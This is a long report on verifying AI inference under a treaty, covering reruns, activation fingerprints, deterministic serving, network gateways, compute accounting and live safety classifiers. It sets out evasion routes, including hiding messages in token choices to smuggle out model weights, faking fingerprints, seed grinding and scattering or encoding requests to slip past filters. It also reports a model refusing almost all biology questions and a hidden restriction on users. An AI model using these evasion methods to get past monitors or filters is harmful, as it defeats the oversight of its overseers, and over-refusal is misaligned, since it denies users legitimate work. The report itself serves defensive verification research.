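The method missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different types of chip, which widened the range of acceptable noise. When the Verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every alteration in all three models.

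For a treaty, the most important case is probably a forbidden model whose answers the Prover records as an approved model's. These answers should match a rerun at least as poorly as answers generated with the wrong seed, so about 100 tokens, less than one typical answer, might expose the substitution. Detecting an 8-bit cache took up to 10,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 600 tokens. The test can therefore show that an operator habitually uses such a cache, but not which answers it affected.

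A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would be far too high, because at the 3 million checks a day in the earlier example, 30,000 honest records would fail daily. The Verifier could choose a stricter threshold, but the experiment is too small to show how rare false alarms would then become. The test data came to roughly 300,000 tokens for each set-up, enough for only about 3,000 separate batches of 100 tokens, which is too few to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

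Someone also has to decide which differences are compatible with honest work. Karvonen and colleagues left one widely used program, Hugging Face Transformers, out of their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B because its ordinary noise was about as large as the effect of an 8-bit cache. They also tested five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, and two returned outputs that diverged from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older template for laying out the conversation. An inference plan would have to specify such details, or the Verifier would keep investigating harmless differences.

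### Fingerprints of the internal state

A slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens as the original, so comparing tokens is a coarse test. The activation version of DiFR instead compares activations, the numbers the model computes internally. During the original run, the operator multiplies the long list of activations at a given token by a random matrix that both sides know, producing a much shorter list. The Verifier does the same in the rerun and measures the distance between the two short lists. This method detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2 tokens and an 8-bit cache from about 16.

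*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a different fingerprint. Every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The numbers and their positions fit into 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. A service producing a trillion tokens a day would need about 8 terabytes a day for these fingerprints, only twice as much as for the tokens themselves.

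TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ substantially in size from those in the rerun, and it also has two limits on smaller differences. In honest runs on A100 and RTX 4090 chips with different software, at most 28 numbers differed that much. At least 67 did when the operator had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 did when it had used another model. Ong and colleagues therefore had no false alarms and no misses, but they acknowledge that small changes to a prompt and light retraining of a model are much harder to detect. Activation-DiFR is better at detecting small changes. With an A100 on the operator's side and an H200 on the Verifier's, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly, while TOPLOC needed 32.

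Both kinds of fingerprint show that the declared model processed the recorded text, but not that it wrote the text, which is a serious weakness against a hostile Prover. The Prover could write an answer with a forbidden model, run the text through the declared model in one quick pass, and record a perfect fingerprint. Only the token test, with its fixed seed, checks whether the declared model would have chosen those words. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the token test with a fingerprint for critical uses.

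The seed also makes the token test hard to fool. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures only how likely the recorded text is on average under the approved model. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an operator with altered weights fooled this simpler test by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right, but the same method did not fool Token-DiFR.

### Removing the noise

If honest runs always matched to the last bit, the cluster would need no threshold. Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, can produce such matches on a given type of chip. The software can then no longer pick the fastest kernel for each batch, so it runs more slowly. Gond and colleagues measured a 24 to 36 per cent loss of speed with SGLang, a widely used serving program whose deterministic mode uses such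 kernels. Better engineering may reduce the loss, since DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

#### LLM-42: write, check and roll back

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington published in January 2026, keeps the ordinary kernels for writing and corrects the text before the user sees it:

1. The ordinary software writes a stretch of text, for example 64 tokens, in whatever batches are fastest.
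2. The model processes the stretch again in one parallel pass. This pass always has the same size, so it always adds in the same order.
3. If both passes give the same tokens, the system releases them to the user.
4. If they differ, the system keeps the tokens before the first difference, adds the second pass's choice at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

More than half of the requests needed no correction. When one request in eleven had to be reproducible, output fell by about 2 per cent, from 931 tokens a second to 911. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven requests and produced 415 tokens a second.

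This advantage largely disappears under a treaty, because the Verifier may pick any record and so every request has to be reproducible. When every request had to be reproducible, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads. On the eighth, a set of ordinary chats, SGLang's deterministic mode lost 36 per cent of its speed and LLM-42 was 6 per cent slower still, a total loss of about 40 per cent for LLM-42. These speeds come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and LLM-42 can't yet reuse stored results between requests, which many services do to save work.

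LLM-42 checks every token before release, as live verification would, but a forbidden model would pass because the check uses the same weights as the original run. The operator also runs the check on its own machines and for its own benefit. LLM-42 does show that a service can recheck all its output before release and remain usable, though the worst-case overhead is about four times Cankaya's limit of 10 per cent.

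#### EigenAI: one type of chip

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), from a company that sells verifiable inference, reports the smallest slowdown. The team fixed the type of chip and every software version and wrote their own kernels, which made the model only 1.8 per cent slower. They ran a set of 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 servers, and the results matched to the last bit in all 10,000 runs. However, they measured the slowdown with batches of 8 requests and varied the batch size by only 20 per cent when they tested for matches. A busy service may combine hundreds of requests, and its load can change far more.

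When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the results matched. The Verifier would therefore need the same type of chip as the Prover. Alves and colleagues also found mismatches caused by faulty memory, and these stopped once they turned on error correction.

#### Vosti: a proof for the serving software

Besides changing the batch size, a running service may divide a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, give the same results despite such changes. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every test. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind, and vLLM's results matched in none of the 90 tests that varied the chunks.

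Reruns are fast when the Verifier can check the finished text in one parallel pass instead of generating it again token by token. In a test comparing the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, SGLang's deterministic mode gave identical scores in at most 5 of 384 comparisons. If the scores differ, the Verifier has to regenerate the text slowly, tolerate some noise, or imitate the original arithmetic.

Vosti is a new serving program that avoids these mismatches. Qin and colleagues defined determinism mathematically. For a fixed model and set-up, requests with the same prompt and random state must get identical scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They used proof-checking software to show that Vosti meets this definition, assuming the compiler and chip behave as expected. Vosti also passed all 5,488 of their tests on seven models with up to 31 billion weights.

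On an H200, Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the ordinary modes of both programs. It runs on only one chip and does not support models with many sub-networks, so it could not serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Determinism also does not guarantee a correct answer. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

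### Reproducing the noise

The operator may not need to remove the noise if the Verifier can reproduce it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran ordinary serving software without deterministic settings. The results were identical to the bit when the chip type, software, model, prompt and batch size stayed the same, even on A100s from two different hosting companies. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, a recent large model. Their kernels let parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished. A treaty could ban such kernels, since alternatives exist.

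Cankaya's program for exact reruns imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, including the way each one rounds. For one part of the model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million numbers tested exactly. This could make the trusted cluster easier to build, because each side could use ordinary processors of its choice instead of AI chips.

The imitation is slow. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 records a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about 3 server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least 10 times as many with the overhead of imitating a chip. At that rate, checking 3 million records a day would take about 28,000 processors. The method therefore suits rules for which a few thousand samples are enough.

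The method is less certain to work for the largest models. Karvonen and colleagues warn that in models with many sub-networks, the other requests in a batch can affect which sub-networks process a token. If so, knowing the batch size would not be enough for an exact rerun, and the Prover would have to record whole batches. In Cankaya's experiments, which included models of this type, the content of the other requests never affected the result. But these were small tests on rented servers, and the imitation program does not cover such models yet.

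Reproducing the rounding noise can also reveal more than removing it. If a Prover adds an unreported request to a batch, the rounding in the other answers may change, and an exact rerun with the declared batch size would then fail to match them. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence because they keep the rounding the same at any batch size.

### What tolerance leaves open

A statistical test has to accept small differences, so an operator can make small changes without failing it. Many of these changes would not matter under a treaty. For example, raising the temperature slightly doesn't make an approved model give weapons advice. Light retraining is more worrying, because it might stop a model from refusing dangerous requests while leaving most of its other answers almost unchanged. A rerun that included the answers to those requests would probably expose the retraining, because the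 approved model would have refused. But if the Verifier sampled only harmless answers, the retrained model could pass.

Tolerance also leaves room for hidden messages. When two tokens are almost tied, the test has to accept either, so a Prover could use its choices to send information to someone who knows what to look for. It might smuggle a model's weights out of a monitored data centre this way, inside ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) shows that this kind of test can make such smuggling hundreds of times slower, with few false alarms. Cankaya objects that statistical tests can limit the hidden flow but not stop it. A strict limit may be enough to protect a file as large as a model's weights, because stealing it would take far longer, but it gives much less protection to a secret that fits into a few words.

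An exact rerun leaves no choice between near-ties, but a Prover that can choose the seed could still try many seeds and keep one that gives a suitable wording. To prevent this, the Verifier could supply the seeds, or the two sides could agree on a formula that derives them from each request.

### A test under production conditions

The experiments so far used mostly small models, few chips and alterations that the researchers chose themselves. Baker and colleagues describe testing for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem, and they recommend pilot programmes and attacks by independent teams.

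A convincing trial would run a frontier-sized model on several types of chip at full load. An independent team would secretly alter some of the work, for instance by using a different model for a few requests, lightly retraining the model or hiding messages in its answers. The checkers would receive only the records and the declared settings, and would have to report which records were false. False alarms would count as much as misses.

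Such a trial could also measure how rare false alarms are. By the same rule of thumb as for sampling, if none of 3 million honest records failed, the Verifier could be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million. At 600 tokens per answer, 3 million records would contain 1.8 billion tokens, which the 32 chips in the LMSYS test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would generate in about 22 hours. The reruns would need more computing time, and the measurement would have to be repeated for each type of chip, but a large AI company could easily provide the hardware.

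## Can the Verifier know that nothing ran unrecorded?

A rerun can only test a record that exists. If the Prover runs a forbidden model on 50 of its chips and records nothing, its records may all be true, and the trusted cluster will pass them. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks. The Verifier has to establish that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, and also that no undeclared work took place, either on chips it knows about or in data centres it doesn't know about.

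Even perfect checks of declared work prove nothing about undeclared work. A rational Prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues treat a verification system as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose reruns have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a false record, but unrecorded work has only a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. A rational Prover would then leave the work unrecorded and face a risk of about 10 per cent, which better reruns would not raise.

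Chips that had to log all their own work would solve much of this problem, but rivals may not trust them. Without such chips, the Verifier can watch the data moving in and out of the machines, or calculate how much work the machines could have done and compare that with what the Prover declared. It can also make the machines less useful for secret work by slowing the links between them or clearing their memory.

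### Where a network tap can sit

A network tap can sit on the cables that join the data centre to the outside world, on the network between servers, or on the links between chips in a group. Taps further in have to handle more data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips sends out about 40 gigabytes a second at full speed. In Nvidia's latest Blackwell racks, the network between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second in each direction for every chip. The links that join 72 chips into one group can carry 1.8 terabytes a second per chip, counting both directions. This adds up to about 130 terabytes a second for the rack, over 3,000 times the estimated outgoing traffic of the whole site.

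The innermost links are also awkward to tap because in these racks they are copper cables, so a glass splitter can't copy the signal.

The outer cables are the easiest place to start, but a tap there misses any work whose results stay in the building. A tap between servers would record some of that work, because a job that spans several servers has to send intermediate results across the network. It would still miss a job that fits inside one server, and a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can hold a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even with a complete record of the traffic between chips, the Verifier would need a way to prove from that data that the chips ran the declared job and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

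### A gateway without a shared chip

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for the outer cables, just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers, because a sender could hide a message in them. It also releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message. It sends the Verifier only hashes of the contents.

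The new values in the headers have to be unpredictable, or outside attackers could hijack a connection by guessing them. But if one side picked the values alone, it could hide coded messages in them, so the two sides pick them together. Each side's device commits to a list of random numbers, then both devices reveal their lists, and the gateway combines the two lists bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one of the lists was.

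The gateway has no part that both sides must trust, because each side can check the other's parts through glass splitters. The Verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, and the Prover relies on a separate device that evens out their timing.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for a site that sends out 40 gigabytes (about 320 gigabits) a second. Specialised hardware should close most of that gap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second with 13 per cent of its circuits. Other researchers have built devices that clean up headers at 100 gigabits a second. Even in the most wasteful format, the drives to store a year of outgoing traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the site's cost.

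The harder problem is that some information still gets through. If reruns tolerate small differences, the Prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. On a site with 200,000 busy chips, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would close this channel, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked hardware failures could still carry about a kilobit a day. That is far too slow to steal a model, but enough for a hidden job to report a flaw it had found in a rival's software.

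The design also assumes that guards or cameras cover every other way out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the design does more to stop the results of hidden work from getting out than to prevent the work itself, and that a hidden job with a very short result calls for a separate check on how much computing the chips are doing.

### Counting chip-hours

If the Verifier knows how many chips there are and how long each declared job should have taken, it can subtract the time for declared work from the total chip time available. The chips could have done unrecorded work in the time left over. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. They prefer tracking computation to tracking electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up far less physical space than chips.

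An AI chip draws much more power at work than at rest, so a power meter on each rack can show whether chips that the Prover lists as idle really are idle. But different jobs can produce similar power readings, so the Prover could hide extra work from the meter by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. To catch this, the Verifier has to rerun a sample of the declared jobs on the same kind of chip and time them.

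Timing jobs fairly is difficult because efficiency varies so much. LMSYS got 703 tokens a second from each chip in its test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cankaya and colleagues cite about 14,800 tokens a second for an eight-chip server running earlier DeepSeek models, or 1,850 per chip. Part of the difference comes from the models, but the batch size and the layout matter too. An operator that declared a slow set-up and used a fast one would gain spare time that no meter could detect, although an exact rerun might expose the false batch size. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible efficiency and expected power draw as an open research problem.

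The following budget, with invented figures, covers one day at a site with 100,000 chips.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers, timed by sample reruns | 1,776,000 | 74% |
| Loading models, tests and content filters | 240,000 | 10% |
| Idle, according to power meters | 168,000 | 7% |
| Broken or switched off | 96,000 | 4% |
| Unexplained | 120,000 | 5% |
| Total available (100,000 × 24) | 2,400,000 | 100% |

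The unexplained 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips running around the clock. At the rate in the LMSYS test, they could generate about 300 billion tokens a day, or 300 million answers of a thousand tokens each. They could also train a model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the AI company Reflection trained its model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks, and then on about 10,500 for another four. With 5,000 of these chips, the same work would take about three months.

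Most of a gap this size may come from errors in timing honest jobs, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A 5 per cent error in the first row alone would throw the total off by 88,800 chip-hours, which is a day's work for 3,700 chips. Random errors largely cancel out over many jobs, but a consistent error adds up, and a Prover that wanted spare chip time would try to create one.

Whether the Verifier can accept the gap depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large-scale work, defined as using thousands of chips for several months. A gap of 5,000 chips is big enough to hide work on that scale. The Verifier would have to account for 99.97 per cent of the site's time to reduce the hidden capacity to 32 chips, the number LMSYS used in its larger test. Those 32 chips could still produce nearly two million answers a day. Compute accounting can therefore support a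 limit on very large amounts of computation, but it can't show that nobody asked a hidden model for a nerve-agent recipe.

### Clearing the memory

A hidden model also has to be stored somewhere. From time to time, the Verifier could send a machine enough random data to fill its memory and ask for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it must have overwritten what it held before. The Prover then reloads the approved weights through a cable with a tap on it. If the wipe was complete, a forbidden model could only return through a monitored cable too.

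This would help enforce a list of approved models even where the chip-hours aren't fully accounted for, because spare time is less useful without a forbidden model to run. It would not stop the Prover from using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

Wiping the chips' own memory could be quick. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of it, which a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill in 15 seconds. But a server also has ordinary memory and drives, and the drives can hold far more. An early test by Amodo took about a day for one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. At that speed, the operator would lose a seventh of its capacity to a weekly wipe. Keeping the drives outside the racks would leave much less to clear.

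### A speed limit between servers

If the rule is only that certain chips may answer questions but not train large models, a cruder control may be enough. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested one that measures only the volume of traffic between servers, not its content. Copies of a model that train together have to keep exchanging the changes to their weights, while copies that answer questions don't need to exchange anything. For DeepSeek-R1, an older model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training takes over 100 gigabytes a second per server, while an inference server with 72 chips needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

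A small prototype used two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit cable. Software on each server reported its network traffic every 15 seconds, and a separate program raised an alarm if the traffic passed a threshold.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text answers (Llama 2 70B) | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Short videos (Wan2.2) | Below 1 megabyte a second |
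| Images (Stable Diffusion XL) | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Ordinary training (Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral model) | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| Training with rare exchanges (Llama 3.1 8B) | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |

A threshold of 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference in all these tests. The test in the last row used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for 500 steps before the servers combine their results. DiLoCo cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still exceeded the threshold. Loading a model for inference also exceeded it, so the rule would need an exception for loading.

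The limit could also physically slow the traffic. At 1 megabyte a second, a full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 11.6 days to send. But if the Prover could compress its updates a hundredfold without spoiling the training, each would take less than three hours. The usefulness of the limit therefore depends on how far low-communication training advances, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin recognise.

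They also warn that the Prover could easily fake the readings in their version, because the monitoring software runs on the Prover's own servers. Amodo has prototyped a limiter on separate network processors, which might be harder to tamper with. Large models pose another difficulty because they need more than one server. The 32 chips in the LMSYS test have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so the limit would have to go around the whole group. Training small enough to fit inside the group would then escape the limit.

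Traffic volume also can't show which of two models is answering, so this control can't help enforce a list of approved models. It would work better combined with other measures. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers bandwidth limits together with unplugged cables, regular wipes and sampled reruns. Its author knew of no prototype good enough to slow training substantially, and so leaves open whether governments could introduce such checks quickly.

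### Training that consists of inference

Even the crude rule has a weak point, because much of modern training is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Lambert reports that this stage now generally uses more computation than the initial training on text, and that much of that computation goes into generating the attempts. Beam generated over 100 million attempts. A chip that generates attempts does much the same work as a chip that serves customers, so the Prover could generate attempts on monitored chips and adjust the weights elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that bandwidth limits may not stop it.

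A list of approved models is a better defence. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights, and the model's next attempts normally use the new ones. If the monitored chips may run only approved weights, the Prover cannot load the new ones openly. If it loads them secretly, reruns with the approved weights should start to fail. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of inference-only verification, which requires that the monitored chips do nothing except inference from permitted models.

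The Prover could still leave the approved model unchanged and use that model's attempts to train a different model elsewhere. A bandwidth limit would hardly help, because text is compact. If each of Beam's 100 million attempts had been 10,000 tokens long, they would have totalled a trillion tokens. The service in the earlier example writes that much in a day, so attempts spread over four weeks would make up less than 4 per cent of its output. Random sampling would turn up many of these records, but the Verifier would also have to recognise them as training material, and a developer's programming problems can look just like a customer's.

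The other model still needs chips for its own training, so the Verifier's remaining defence is to ensure that few chips exist outside the monitored sites. Taps and meters can't find an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that states look for such sites through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and their own intelligence services, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods need little new technology, and a secret project with thousands of chips would probably involve many people who might talk. However, the methods' success depends on how loyal those people are and how well they lie, which is hard to predict. A small site would be much easier to keep secret because it needs few people.

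### Whether to start with inference

Lui reports growing interest among verification researchers in checking inference before training. AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, proposes first checking that chips do only inference and later adding checks on training. This order makes technical sense because the Verifier can compare an approved model with a fixed fingerprint, whereas the weights in a training run change at every step. Inference-only checks could also support an international pause on training during which customers keep their existing services.

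In December 2026, Lui warned against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. Lui considers the work on inference useful and does not argue for moving all the effort to training. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

That difference could decide whether states sign an agreement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of an AI company that uses 64 per cent of its computation to make its models more capable and only 19 per cent to serve customers. If an inference-only rule covered all its chips, the company would have to stop or convert almost two-thirds of its work. States might accept this in an emergency, but otherwise they may prefer an agreement that limits training without ending it, which inference-only tools could not verify. States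 could also combine the two approaches by reserving some sites for inference and allowing training at a few others under closer inspection.

Having inference checks ready early would also make a pause on training much less costly. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a non-specialist, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools to verify anything more selective are not ready. Inspectors and satellites could confirm that the sites were closed, but working inference checks would allow the sites to reopen.

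### Disclosing how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a step that requires no pause. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computation between uses such as capabilities research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

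For example, a rule might make a company wait before its own staff can use a new model. The auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal jobs used the model, which they could do only if they knew about every job. Lifland's auditors therefore have to check the declared work and rule out undeclared work, the same two tasks that Baker and colleagues give the Verifier.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen say that each company would keep a database of all its jobs, with details such as the chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and data. The totals for each kind of use would go into a public report. They argue that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even then. This is a forecast, and only a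 trial with participants determined to cheat would show whether it holds.

If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total computation, it would be 6,000 chips on a site of 100,000, slightly more than the gap in the budget above. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computation from January 2027. With an error of 6 percentage points, a company could report 15 per cent and use 21. That would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, since the company in their example starts from 64 per cent. The same error would matter much more under a rule that bans a particular model or use outright, because it could hide thousands of chips doing only forbidden work.

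## Can rules about content and purpose be checked live?

A complete record would show which model a company ran and how much, but someone or something would still have to interpret each exchange to judge whether it helped someone build a weapon. AI companies already use software to make this judgement while their models run. Anthropic, for example, checks every request to its models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model may answer instead.

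### Filters that already run live

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system with two filters, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. The system added 23 per cent to the computation and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. Attackers could evade the filters by scattering a forbidden request through a long, innocent text, or by having the model answer in coded language that meant nothing without the prompt.

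Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the prompt. This increased the computation needed for filtering by 50 per cent, so they later put a probe in front of it, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally instead of the text. A probe that reads every layer of an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small language model used as a filter needs about 8 billion. In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to the text filter. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to block those exchanges.

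The finished system adds 3.5 per cent as much computation as the older design. If the older design still adds about 23 per cent, the new one adds less than 1 per cent, which would meet even Cankaya's ideal for verification overhead. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness in some 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

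Harmful hacking requests are harder to filter than requests about weapons of mass destruction, because they closely resemble ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read only the user's prompt. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probe the researchers selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The table compares its errors with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when that 2025 model is used as a filter.

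| Prompts | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless requests about security | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in one short prompt | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Reflection, the company that trained Beam, built a probe that also reads the answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe scores every token. In the paper's speed test, each token reached the user only after it had been scored. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. It also flagged 5.4 per cent of the harmless sessions in the same test set and 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

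When the probe shared the four chips that ran Beam, output fell by 4.8 per cent with 64 users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6 per cent but required a quarter more hardware. Sharing is therefore cheaper, and it easily fits the time budget for live checking.

A language model labelled the test passages, and Alfano and colleagues left out any on which its reasoning did not reach a clear verdict. The 93.1 per cent detection rate therefore applies to fairly clear cases, not to the unclear ones that two states would probably argue about.

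The attackers in these tests also knew less than a hostile Prover would. In a replay of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe cut the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27 per cent to 0.56 per cent, but the attackers could not adapt to the probe, as a Prover with its own copy of the probe could.

### Evidence that the filter ran

These companies know their filters are on, but outsiders do not. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with developing advanced AI in a way that users could not see. The company later apologised and said it would make the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026).

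Outsiders can test how well a filter works, but a good result does not show that the filter stays on afterwards. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's security filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

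The inference plan would have to name the exact filter and its settings, because companies mean different things by filtering. Ansari found a different design at each of four providers. Anthropic filters on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a separate checking service that app developers have to call themselves. Google lets customers set how strict the filter is for each of four categories of harm, and Amazon sells a filter that customers configure themselves.

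#### Attesting the filter

Attestation could show that the named filter handled a particular answer. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working example in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an open-source filter into a program that all of an AI agent's messages had to pass through, and ran the program in protected hardware at Amazon. For each answer, the hardware signs a report that covers the program, the request and the answer. Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code, the report or the answer in 210 trials, and the check detected the change every time.

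The protected version took 25 to 38 per cent longer to filter and answer messages, and signing took another tenth of a second. It also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much, but both machines were small and general-purpose, so that ratio is a poor guide to AI servers. A better estimate for a treaty adds the 4.8 per cent loss from Reflection's probe to the roughly 3 per cent loss from confidential computing on eight AI chips. The total of about 8 per cent is just within Cankaya's limit of 10 per cent.

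In the experiment, the protected program called all its language models through outside services, so the user had to trust those services to run the right model. Under a treaty, the filter's model would have to run inside the protected hardware too. The filter can also make mistakes even when the report is valid. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages.

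Filters also change often. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's security classifier within three weeks of the model's release and its biology classifier about five weeks later. The Verifier would have to approve every new version before the Prover could use it. If approval took months, the Prover would have to keep running a filter with a known hole.

#### Rerunning the filter

The Verifier could instead have the trusted cluster rerun the agreed filter on recorded exchanges. If the filter flags an answer that the user received, the Prover must have switched the filter off, altered it or ignored it. Rounding can tip a borderline score, so only clear cases should count. A text filter needs only the recorded text. A probe also needs the model's internal numbers, but the cluster already recomputes these when it reruns the model to check the record, so the probe adds almost no computation.

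A text filter might even need so little computation that it could be rerun on every record. Before adding the probe, Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair of text filters, one small and one larger, which used 27.8 per cent as much computation as the older design. If the older design adds 23 per cent to a model's computation, rerunning the pair on every record would take about 6 per cent as much computation as the model. For a site with 100,000 chips, however, that would require a trusted cluster of about 6,000 chips instead of three racks. Sampling would still be necessary unless the two sides could secure a cluster of that size.

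Both methods work best if the treaty names a filter. Software can check a rule such as "run version 3 of this filter on every request and withhold whatever it flags", and with attestation it could do so live. It cannot check "give no help with chemical weapons" in the same way, because no program reliably recognises such help. The drawback is that a state would comply with the rule even when the filter missed a forbidden answer.

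### Rules that depend on context

Some rules can't be checked from the text alone, even by a perfect reader. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and fixing a known bug is benign. Another category, "high-risk dual use", includes breaking into a system to test its defences. As in the earlier example of the security engineer and the criminal, the text does not show who is asking or whether they are authorised, so Fable 5 is meant to block these requests from everyone until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts.

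Biology has the same problem. Making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Fable 5 therefore refused almost all biology questions at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier then cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 still does not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which makes it unusable for professional drug research.

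States could write a similarly broad rule into a treaty. A ban on all virology is much easier to check than a ban on harmful virology, but it would stop useful research. States would then want to exempt vetted laboratories, so the check would depend on who the user is.

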